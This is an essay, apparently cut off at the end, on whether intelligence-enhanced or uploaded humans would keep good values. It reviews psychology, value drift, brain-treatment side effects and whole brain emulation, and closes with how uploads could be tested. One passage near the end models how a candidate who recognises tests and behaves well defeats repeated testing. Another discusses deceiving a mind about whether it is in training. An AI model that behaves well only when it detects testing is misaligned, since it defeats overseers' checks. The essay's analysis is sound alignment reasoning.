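The most encouraging evidence for Harris comes from *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) measured people's intelligence and then had them play the prisoner's dilemma with others whose scores were similar. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or betray. Both earn 48 units if they cooperate and 25 if they betray each other. If only one betrays, the betrayer earns 50 and the other player 12. The same pair keeps playing, and after each round there is some chance that the game ends.

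In a 2014 version of the study *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, more and less intelligent groups cooperated about equally at the start. The more intelligent groups then rose to almost full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the others. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more, but that effect was temporary.

Whether this is evidence of better character depends on why the clever players cooperated. Betrayal gains a player 2 units once. If the partner then retaliates for the rest of the game, it costs 23 units in every later round. So cooperation pays if

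G ≤ L × δ / (1 − δ)

where G is the immediate gain from betrayal, L is the loss in each later round, and δ is the chance of another round. With these payoffs, cooperation pays whenever δ is above 8%. A selfish player who thought ahead would therefore cooperate. Proto and colleagues expected less intelligent players to do worse because they would sometimes neglect a rule they had meant to follow and take the immediate gain. Their results fit this, since intelligence mattered most in games where a short-run gain led to a long-run loss. Intelligence seems to have helped people pursue their own interests consistently. If the weaker player couldn't retaliate, L would be zero, and the same skill would favour betrayal.

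An experiment by Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009), with trainee truck drivers, is harder to explain by self-interest. One player could send money to another, who could then return some or keep everything, and they played only once. People with higher IQ scores sent more. As second players, they also returned more to partners who had trusted them, which is some evidence that cleverer people repay trust even when they don't have to. But they returned less to partners who had not trusted them.

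Players in these games did not normally know how clever their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when the researchers told them, because the more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In another game, both players gained by coordinating but each preferred a different outcome. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred. According to Lambrecht and colleagues, they conceded when the inequality was larger, perhaps because they would have lost more by failing to agree. Everyone would presumably know who was enhanced, so this experiment is closer to the relation between enhanced and ordinary people than the one in which players met their equals.

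### Dark traits and crime

Psychologists have also asked whether intelligence goes with the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy. Clever people might have more of these traits because they can exploit others and get away with it, or less clever people might have more because honest routes to success are harder for them. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants and found support for neither idea. The average correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. Even if the largest of these were real, raising someone's IQ by 30 points would be expected to lower the trait by only a tenth of a standard deviation, for example from the 50th percentile to the 46th.

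Machiavellianism rose slightly with intelligence among students (0.08) but fell slightly among other adults (−0.04). O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and nearly all the remaining participants lived in the United States or Canada. They also note that participants rated their own personalities, and a clever manipulator has reason to answer misleadingly.

Newer studies have mostly found the same. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Michels, drew on 143 studies and found correlations between intelligence and the dark triad traits of −0.06 to 0.08, according to the website Clearer Thinking. In Clearer Thinking's own sample of 701 people, those with higher IQs were less narcissistic (−0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24) but no less Machiavellian. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*,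 a 2019 meta-analysis, found a small negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy overall (about −0.07), but a slight positive correlation for the component that covers charm and deceit. That component would matter most in an enhanced person because others would have the most trouble detecting it.

The link with crime is clearer. Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) compared the intelligence scores of 700,514 Swedish men at about 18 with their later convictions for violent crime. Each extra 15 IQ points was associated with a 0.19 standard deviation lower underlying tendency to be convicted. Between full brothers, the difference was only 0.10, so something that brothers share, such as their upbringing, seems to explain part of the link. The rest could be an effect of intelligence on behaviour, perhaps because clever boys do better at school and work and so have more to lose. But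 conviction records include only offenders who are caught, and clever offenders are presumably better at avoiding capture.

### Reasoning on behalf of one's own side

Harris's argument also assumes that clever people use their reasoning to find out what is true. Dan Kahan, who studies how people interpret evidence about political questions, gave a reason to doubt this. He and his colleagues showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More patients got better with the cream than without it, but their recovery rate was lower, 75% against 84%, so the results show that the cream does not work. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right.

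Other participants saw the same kind of table presented as a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. They were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points among those who were good with numbers and 25 among those who were not. Kahan argued that people who can work out the proportions make the effort mainly when their first impression is unwelcome. An earlier survey by his group had found that Americans with the greatest scientific knowledge and numerical skill were the most divided about climate change.

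The experiment has not held up well. A preregistered replication led by Emil Persson in 2021 found little sign that numerical skill made political bias worse. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between the two in a large probability sample of Americans. The climate survey result may also have an explanation other than bias, since people who read more about a subject will know more of their own side's arguments.

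The failed replications still don't support Harris. In 2013 Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed experiments on the tendency to favour one's own side and concluded that it has very little relation to intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step beyond Einstein would learn to catch their own rationalisations. Within the ordinary range, a higher IQ does not seem to bring that habit, so their hope depends on something changing at higher levels of intelligence.

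### Why the figures don't reach far

About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the participants in O'Boyle and colleagues' meta-analysis were typical of the population, about 14 of them would have scores that high. Many were students, so the true number is probably higher, but still far too low to reveal a pattern found only among very intelligent people. O'Boyle and colleagues suspect that the relation may not follow a straight line.

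The criminologist James Oleson compared 465 adults whose IQs averaged about 149 with 756 whose IQs averaged about 115, and the first group reported somewhat more offending. This is only weak evidence that the trend might change at very high IQs, because people who join such a study may be unusual in other ways and some may boast about offending. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about extending the Swedish result to people whom conscription data hardly cover.

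Even a precise correlation among ordinary people would not show how raising a person's intelligence affects their character. Naturally clever children often grow up in richer and calmer homes, and the comparison between Swedish brothers suggests how much such differences can matter. Everyone in these studies also lived among people who could understand them and refuse to deal with them. If intelligence makes people law-abiding mainly by helping them see that crime is against their interests, the effect should weaken, or even reverse, when crime would benefit them.

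In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists our ignorance of what people are like at the extremes of intelligence among the objections to his own programme. If very able people shared some strong tendency, it would have a large effect on a world with many of them, and large changes that nobody chose are more often bad than good. This is a reason to study each small increase in intelligence closely before trying the next. It is a weaker reason to refuse all increases, since leaving intelligence as it is also has unpredictable effects.

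### More capable but not wiser

The evidence on bias suggests that raising IQ would leave at least one part of good judgement roughly unchanged, which gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's comparison with a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The comparison is too mild in one way, because a group of adults could still restrain the toddler, whereas ordinary people might not be able to restrain a greatly enhanced adult even by acting together.

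He applies the same idea to research. Making AI safe, he suggests, depends heavily on qualities that IQ tests measure poorly, such as patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas. He compares these to the part of a computation that faster hardware can't speed up. If s is the share of the work that enhancement leaves untouched, and f is how many times faster the rest becomes, then

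speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / f)

Suppose that enhancement made ordinary problem-solving ten times faster but left the other qualities unchanged. Safety research would go 1.8 times as fast if half of it depended on those qualities, while work on more powerful AI would go 5.3 times as fast if only a tenth of it did. These shares are invented, but the example shows how people with good intentions could make the world more dangerous by becoming cleverer.

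One commenter on the essay would like to raise people's scores on a test of wisdom, a "WQ" alongside IQ. He thinks wisdom is easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence but harder to increase with drugs or genes. No WQ test exists for embryo-selection companies to use.

Dai made the most pointed objection in the same discussion, arguing that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, probably has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Taking his own IQ to be 145, he estimated that about 11 million people are smarter than he is, and observed that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to do anything about the risk of extinction from AI. Ten years earlier, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about it, but he found that less likely now. If he is right, enhancement would not fix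 humanity's lack of strategic competence and might create more and harder strategic problems.

Another participant objected that the figure of 11 million assumes a world average IQ of 100, which is too high. Dai's later estimates ranged from 1 million to about 7.5 million, but his argument does not depend on which is right. A better objection is that intelligence could have a strong effect even if "almost none" of the 11 million work on the problem. If a thousand of them did, and a thousand of the other 8 billion people did, the cleverer group would be more than 700 times as likely to work on it, although 99.99% of that group would not. Some of them may also have considered the risk and judged it small, which Dai would count as a strategic mistake.

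Benson-Tilsen replied that it was a good question what strategic competence would look like after large-scale enhancement, and that he was still thinking it through. He expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable. But he thought Dai's point also made it important to influence other traits, through good parenting or perhaps genetics, and to improve the intellectual environment enhanced children would grow up in.

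## Would human values hold as a mind's reach grows?

Good parenting and good company might give an enhanced child decent values, but those values would have to last through a life unlike anyone else's. Someone who gains far more resources may act on wishes they previously lacked the means to pursue. Someone who can think about morality for longer, or better, than anyone before them may reach conclusions that nobody else accepts. A treatment that raises ability may also alter the parts of the brain that produce motives. The evidence for each of these possibilities is different.

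### More resources, same values

More resources can change how people behave even if their values stay exactly the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that Ana and Ben each have 100 units of wealth and give away 5. Ana chooses her own spending c and her giving g so as to maximise

95 ln(c) + g

Ana's satisfaction from her own spending, c, is logarithmic, so an extra unit spent on herself adds about 95 / c, which shrinks as c grows. An extra unit of giving always adds 1. She therefore spends 95 on herself and gives away everything beyond that. Ben gives 5% of whatever he has. If each becomes a hundred times richer, going from 100 to 10,000, Ana gives away 9,905 and Ben gives away 500.

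Carla also gives away 5 when she has 100, but she maximises

95 ln(c) + 5 ln(g) + 0.9m

where m is her spending on monuments to herself. At a wealth of 100, one more unit of spending on herself or of giving is worth 1 to her and a unit of monuments only 0.9, so she builds none.

| Wealth | Ana gives | Ben gives | Carla gives | Carla spends on monuments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
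| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 9,905 | 500 | 5.6 | 9,889 |

A sponsor who met the three when they had 100 each could not tell them apart. Their behavior when they were poorer would mislead the sponsor, because Ana then seems the least generous. Even Carla has no reason to suspect that she wants monuments, because she buys none until her wealth passes about 111. Greater ability could have the same effect as greater wealth, because it makes difficult things easy.

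The example bears on a dispute about whether people's wants are ever satisfied. The commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* doubted that having enough would make a ruler generous, and he thinks people's idea of a basic need keeps rising. Two hundred years ago nobody would have called air conditioning a necessity, and now many people in hot countries do. He suggests that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so extra money matters less and less but never stops mattering. Ana's wants follow this rule, yet she still gives nearly everything away. Ben behaves as he does because his wish to give fades at the same rate as his wish to spend. So the commenter may be right that people are insatiable and still be wrong about what a very rich person would do, which depends on which of the person's wishes fades most slowly.

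Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the same point about the far future. As people grow vastly richer, most of their resources should go to the wishes that weaken least as they are satisfied. A wish to help others may be one of these, but so may some selfish wishes, such as wanting two thousand blissful copies of oneself twice as much as one thousand, or wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

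The essay estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return, which looks much more like Ben than Ana. This is weak evidence about people in general, because people who become billionaires may care more about money than most, and some plan to give their fortunes away later or at death. Wealth may also change people's opinions. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee followed British lottery winners in a household survey and reported in 2014 that larger wins made people more likely to move to the political right. Winners were also more inclined to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. But most of the prizes were small, and none made the winner powerful.

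### Agreement that ends where familiar cases end

In a January 2024 essay, Carlsmith asks whether people who agree about everyday morality would still agree if each of them could arrange the whole universe to suit themselves. Nearly every moral outlook approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares these outlooks to railway lines near San Francisco that share a stretch of track. Passengers needn't care which train they are on until the lines split and go to opposite ends of the region. With that much power, someone who wants as much pleasure as possible might fill the universe with drugged rats, while someone devoted to worship might fill it with hymns.

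Carlsmith explains the danger with an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure often stops being good once people aim at it. Two people's preferences may agree closely over the options ordinary life offers. But a very powerful person searches a much larger set of options, most of them strange, and over those the two people's preferences may no longer agree.

Searching through more possible futures is not enough to make Ana's favourite a disaster for Ben. Suppose their ratings of every future follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, however strange the futures become. The future Ana likes best out of a billion would then, on average, give Ben 90% of the gain he would get from his own favourite. It would be a disaster for him only if their agreement broke down among unfamiliar options. Carlsmith grants that anyone who makes this argument needs to say much more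 about when and why that happens.

Carlsmith gives examples of people whose values would lead them to want very different futures. Yudkowsky thinks a future in which people repeated one perfect experience forever, or lived in a simulation without contact with reality, would be worth almost nothing, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with either. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a great deal in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer an empty one.

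Yudkowsky and others fear AI partly because goals close to ours could still lead to terrible outcomes. Carlsmith asks why people shouldn't fear each other's values for the same reason. People might come to agree if they thought for long enough, or they might satisfy their selfish wishes and then act on better ones, but he regards both as convenient hypotheses that nobody has defended. Still, he thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips, and he doubts that we should judge each other by how much we would enjoy one another's perfect universe. So far, checks and balances have prevented a real test of how people would use unchecked power.

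Readers offered several replies to Carlsmith's essay in a discussion under *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. The most useful came from a commenter who pointed out that a person's wishes can refer to other people's. If Ana wants, among other things, for Ben to have what he wants, then her ideal future makes room for his, however odd the two ideals become. Carlsmith's argument is much weaker against a ruler who keeps asking people what they want than against one who pursues a personal picture of the good. The commenter thinks this could work "if you pick the right human", but isn't sure that the concern for others would survive long reflection.

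Another commenter suspects that our moral theories mostly justify what our instincts have already decided. People disagree sharply in surveys about whether to endanger one life to save ten, but he expects that they would act much more alike in a job where they had to choose. If he is right, a greatly enhanced person might revise a theory that led to horrors instead of following it. That is encouraging if instincts still work in strange situations, but Dai doubts that they do.

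### What moral history is evidence of

Millidge argues that human values have already failed to carry over to new conditions, at least from our ancestors' point of view. Most past societies would have seen today's morals as a disastrous decline. We don't see a decline, but an AI whose values had gone astray wouldn't see one in its own change either. He expects the values of enhanced people to drift as ours have.

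The natural reply is that people were learning, and gave up old beliefs because they were wrong. Some changes fit this well. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. That rise is too fast for births and deaths to explain, so millions of people must have changed their minds. Many of them would say they did so after getting to know gay couples, which is a way of learning.

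Forethought gives reasons for doubt. Our own values come from this history, so we naturally like where it led. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now admire a more authoritarian morality and call that progress. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, and may lose that advantage when human labour is no longer worth much. Sometimes values changed because of pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the federal government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so a belief adopted under pressure can become sincere.

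Even real moral progress may have depended on pressure that an enhanced person would not face. Much of it happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do any of this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. If unenhanced people could no longer put pressure on the enhanced, or even make their complaints understood, one of the main causes of past progress would no longer help them.

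A person who did learn faster than everyone else would create a different problem. The essay describes someone trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An enhanced person who saw a moral truth centuries early might have as little chance of explaining it. They could be right and still be unaligned, in the sense used here, if they imposed it on people who could not accept it.

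### Whether reflection brings people together

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that they count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best possible. One reason is that the value of a future may depend on many factors multiplied together. If there were ten factors and a future achieved 90% of what was possible on each, it would achieve only about 35% of the total possible value, and complete failure on any one factor would reduce its value to zero.

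In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether reflection would guide people to this target anyway. They disagree with a surprising number of their draft readers, who thought that it would, and that even a world dictator would probably work out what is good and then do it. They argue that people today agree as much as they do partly because they have done so little moral thinking. Similarly, two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

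People whose values had drifted apart would converge again if something drew them toward the same values, so the question is again how wide the basin of attraction around good values is. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little that could draw people together if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences is best. Shared human nature is far too vague to settle such questions.

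If there are moral facts, people with enough time and ability may well discover them, but might not want to act on them. A person buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after countless years of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Few would give the money to a stranger for that reason. Others may avoid learning what they ought to do, as people avoid lectures about how much they owe to charity. Those who seek advice often choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do.

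In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that could unsettle people in a similar way. According to these arguments, natural selection gave us some of our values for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct, so we should stop trusting those values. The arguments might apply to love of one's own children, for example, and an enhanced person might find them convincing. Dale and Saad propose using them to test whether an AI stays aligned, and sponsors could also use them to test candidates for enhancement. A candidate who merely found the arguments interesting would be safer than one who would quickly act on them.

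MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt the common expectation that, after reflection, humans would agree with one another but not with AI systems or aliens. They think general disagreement and very broad agreement are both more likely, which is awkward for supporters of enhancement. Anything strong enough to bring all humans to exactly the same view, such as overwhelmingly good arguments, would probably work on other kinds of mind too.

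But they ask whether people would reach nearly the best possible future, which is much more than alignment requires. MacAskill estimates that a future in which humanity survives will on average achieve only 5 to 10% of what it could. An enhanced person could fall far short of the best future and still leave everyone else free, safe and well off. People with different ideals can also share resources. If those with ordinary tastes had the Milky Way and those who wanted to maximise happiness had all the other galaxies within reach, both groups would get most of what they hoped for. This arrangement needs several parties with power of their own, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list concentration of power among the main obstacles to it. One reader of Carlsmith's essay says he doesn't know how to reflect well except among people who are roughly his equals.

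### The pill that changes Gandhi

Reflection at least changes values through reasoning, but a drug or an implant could change what someone wants without it. Yudkowsky has long used the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that taking it would lead him to kill them. The example may seem to show that anyone with good values who is free to choose would keep them.

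Alexander's *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012) shows how the protection could fail. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that removes only 1% of his reluctance to kill. He could do a lot of good with the money and would still almost certainly never hurt anyone, so he accepts. He is then slightly less reluctant to kill when the next offer comes, so a series of such offers could gradually erode his reluctance.

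A small calculation shows how this can go on to the end. Suppose that each million dollars is worth 30 units to Gandhi. By his original values, the first pill does 1 unit of harm, the second 2, and so on, because each pill brings him closer to actually killing someone. The original Gandhi would want to stop after 30 pills. But by then he has only 70% of his reluctance left, so the next pill seems to cost about 22 units instead of 31. The felt cost of pill number n is

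n × (1 − (n − 1) / 100)

and it never rises above 25.5. Gandhi therefore takes all hundred pills and approves of every step, although the original Gandhi would have rejected the whole series.

Enhancement could offer the same bargain, with ability in place of money. Yudkowsky and Soares want intelligence to rise slowly, with time to check whether anything has changed. That is good advice, but it will not prevent this kind of drift if each check compares the person only with how they were at the previous step. The checkers need a fixed baseline, such as the person's own answers to hard moral questions before the first treatment. Alexander's Gandhi protects himself by choosing a limit of 95% in advance and giving a friend his most valued possession, which the friend will destroy if he takes a pill beyond that limit. This works only if the friend notices the pill, and an enhanced person might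 be good at hiding further treatment.

A person's motives can change without getting worse. In a passage that appears in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Yudkowsky says that if he learned that brain damage had reduced his ability to care about others, he would take a pill to repair it. He thinks that even a psychopath shares a moral outlook with the rest of us if, knowing all the facts, they would choose to be cured. This suggests asking whether a person would have chosen a change beforehand, had they known everything it would do. Nobody can yet give that information to a candidate for enhancement.

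### What brain treatments have done to people's motives

Doctors already alter motives by accident. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. Drugs called dopamine agonists mimic dopamine and ease the disease's stiffness and slowness. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, often with no history of such behavior.

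Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 that 13.6% of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada had at least one of these problems. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the others. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 French patients for up to five years and found much higher figures, because they counted everyone who developed a problem at any time. About 46% did so within five years, with a rate of about 52% among those who had ever taken an agonist and 12% among those who had not.

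The disease itself doesn't seem to be the main cause. Weintraub's group later found that newly diagnosed patients who had not started treatment had these symptoms no more often than healthy people, and doctors have seen the same problems in people who take the drugs for restless legs. In the French study, the problems gradually went away in most patients who stopped taking agonists. These patients' values may not have changed. Many are ashamed of the gambling and hide it, which suggests that the drug strengthened an urge without making them think it was good. A person with great power and a new urge might still do a lot of damage before shame had any effect.

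The evidence about deep brain stimulation is more disputed. Surgeons place electrodes in a small region deep in the brain, and a device under the skin sends rapid electrical pulses through them. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2007 that patients slowed down when choosing between two similarly good options with the current off, but not with it on. A 2014 report describes a Dutch man, treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, who suddenly became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash and lost interest whenever the batteries ran down.

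Striking cases like this have led many ethicists to write as if stimulation regularly changes who people are. Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles in 2018 and found very few first-hand studies to support the claim. The largest trials are also fairly reassuring. Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues (2018) compared 251 patients who had either stimulation plus drugs or drugs alone. After two years, the stimulation group had fewer impulsive and compulsive problems, probably in large part because stimulation let them cut their medication by 39%.

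Patients and their carers may also disagree about whether the patient has changed. In a small 2015 study by Catharine Lewis and colleagues, about a fifth of 27 patients reported a change in their own personality a year after surgery, while more than 40% of 23 carers reported a change in the patient's. Carers can be wrong too, since a patient who regains independence may seem like a different person to a long-time carer. But if patients tend to miss changes that others notice, an enhanced person's assurance that they feel the same is weak evidence that they haven't changed.

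Doctors in the Netherlands described a harder case in 2004. Brain stimulation relieved a 62-year-old man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he could not manage his own affairs. With the current off, he was bedridden but thought clearly. The doctors switched it off to ask him which he preferred, and he chose to have the current on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They could ask him in his unaltered state because the stimulation was reversible, which would not be possible for someone whose genes or brain connections had permanently changed.

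## What arguments about uploaded people add

The Dutch doctors could consult their patient's unaltered self only because they could switch the current off. With an upload, engineers could do this even after a permanent change, by saving a copy of the person beforehand, running it later and asking what it thought of its successor. But the same software would also let someone multiply the mind, speed it up and rewrite it.

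### How engineers would make an upload

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, divides the task of emulating a brain into three stages. Most work in the field still follows it.

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, in enough detail to show the junctions between neurons. This destroys the brain.
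2. Translate. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, identifies its type and connections, and estimates how it responds to signals.
3. Simulate. A computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom's main hypothesis is that engineers could upload a person without understanding how a brain produces intelligence or kindness. They would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects the others, and simulating these would reproduce the person's behaviour. This appeals to people who worry about AI, because nobody would have to define good motives or teach them to a machine.

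The hypothesis assumes that details below some level don't matter, just as someone copying a computer program can ignore the exact voltages in the chip. Nobody knows where that level lies in the brain, or whether it exists. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that it lay between modelling each neuron's firing and modelling the chemistry inside it. Simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second at the coarse end and 10²⁵ at the fine end, ten million times as many. Some participants thought the coarse end would not capture what distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

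The roadmap therefore separates a "species generic" emulation, which would behave and learn like a human being without resembling anyone in particular, from an individual one. An individual emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity would resemble that person's brain more than any other. Only an individual emulation would let sponsors rely on what they knew about the original. Even so, it could meet this standard and differ from the original in character, just as a man whose character changed after a stroke still resembles his former self more than he resembles anyone else.

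### Where the work stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found complete wiring maps only for very small animals, such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing every neuron in one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

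A wiring map also leaves out much of what neurons do. Researchers have to record living brains to learn that, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recording to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose using worms, fish and flies to learn rules that predict a neuron's activity from its structure, then applying those rules to larger brains.

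Current brain models also mostly omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond. This gap matters for motives, since dopamine drugs gave some Parkinson's patients compulsions they had never had before. An upload with accurate wiring but inaccurate dopamine signalling might remember the original person's childhood and sound like them, but want different things. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left the preservation of personality out of their review.

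Brain emulation has made real progress in 2026, but that progress is easy to overstate. In March the company Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain of more than 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the code Eon released relied on a model that academics had published in 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more cautious, estimating that mapping a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million. Its author thinks a human emulation is plausible within the next few decades. He took up the subject hoping it would make AI safer, but is now less certain that it will because AI is advancing so fast.

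Some projects that sound like uploading would train a model to predict brain data rather than emulate the brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. A model that learns to reproduce recordings may match a brain's behaviour without working as the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. Similarly, a model trained on a kind person's ordinary behaviour might imitate that kindness well and still be no guide to what the person would do with enormous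 power.

### Bostrom's doubts about the advantages

One argument for trusting an upload is that sponsors could choose an adult with a long record of keeping promises and resisting temptation, which no embryo has. A faithful copy would have the same motives as that person. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts this and two other supposed advantages of emulation over AI.

One argument is that people would understand an emulation better than an AI of similar ability. Bostrom agreed that we have long experience of what human minds can do. But knowing how a person thinks now doesn't let us predict how their mind will respond to changes meant to make it smarter, and careful engineers might design an AI to stay understandable as it improved. On this point, today's AI systems make the human option look better than he expected.

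He worried that even a perfect copy might not be safe, because people can be selfish and cruel, and it is hard to predict what a good person would do with a vastly enhanced mind, in alien surroundings, with a chance to rule the world. He granted that an emulation would be more likely than an AI to want recognisably human things. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience might contribute, calls inheriting human traits a double-edged sword because they could include aggression and power-seeking.

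The remaining claim is that emulation would lead to superintelligence more gradually. Emulations would use computing power inefficiently, so at first they might surpass humanity only in speed and numbers. Bostrom was unsure that the transition would be slower, and also unsure that a slow one would be good, since it makes several groups more likely to end up with comparable power. That outcome seems more like an advantage to anyone whose main fear is a person whom nobody can check.

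Bostrom added that emulation would probably not be the last step, because emulations or their employers would eventually build a machine superintelligence. Humanity might then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, likewise describes emulation as a stage that would not last, though it might help in building safe AI.

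Bostrom also feared that brain researchers might learn enough about how the brain learns for someone to build an AI on the same principles, long before they could copy a particular person. Such "neuromorphic" AI could be as hard to understand as a brain and have none of a person's motives, which might make it more dangerous than either a faithful emulation or an AI that engineers had designed to be safe. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a similar concern, that AI developers would exploit partial emulations. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene disagreed, because engineers might copy a brain without learning its algorithms. The 2008 roadmap supports their view. The more recent plan to learn general rules by studying small animals supports Bostrom's, since such rules are more useful to an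 AI developer than a list of parts. But AI companies have come so far without brain maps that partial emulations would probably add less now than they would have in 2014.

Bostrom thinks the case for promoting emulation is strongest for people who are very pessimistic about controlling AI, are not too worried about these side effects, and expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The last condition now looks hard to meet. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and notes that such forecasts are usually about simulating a brain for a few seconds. Uploading, like enhancement, would arrive before AI only if AI development halted for a long time.

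### What software makes possible

Early uploads would not be very fast or numerous. According to the same memo, each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times normal speed. Ten thousand copies would cost at least $200 million an hour. Nothing in principle rules out a mind that lives through years in a day, but it would need far cheaper computing.

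Testing uploads would be valuable from the start. A biological candidate remembers a temptation and so can be surprised by it only once. Engineers could present an upload with the same temptation a thousand times, restoring the same saved state and changing one detail each time. They could also stage the situation that critics fear, in which the upload seems to have gained control of a government and nobody can stop it. Such a test would be much closer to the Ring of Gyges than experiments in which people roll dice for small sums.

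As with the dice test, a clever candidate might see through these tests. Suppose that one candidate in ten would abuse power and that each test exposes half of the bad candidates who take it. After ten independent tests, about one in 9,000 of those who passed would be bad. But if one bad candidate in ten recognises every test and behaves well, about one in 90 of those who passed would be bad, however many more tests the sponsors added.

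Testing a person this way also raises moral problems. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company that treats an emulated woman called Emma as developers treat an AI. Deceiving her about whether she is in training or at work would be an important safeguard. Saving backups might avoid wrongly destroying her, but only by creating more people whom the company might wrong. Training would also put her in states far outside the normal human range, which neuroscientists might not understand. Apart from the ethics, someone who discovered that she had lived through a thousand staged betrayals might have good reason to stop trusting the people who staged them.

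### An army of one person

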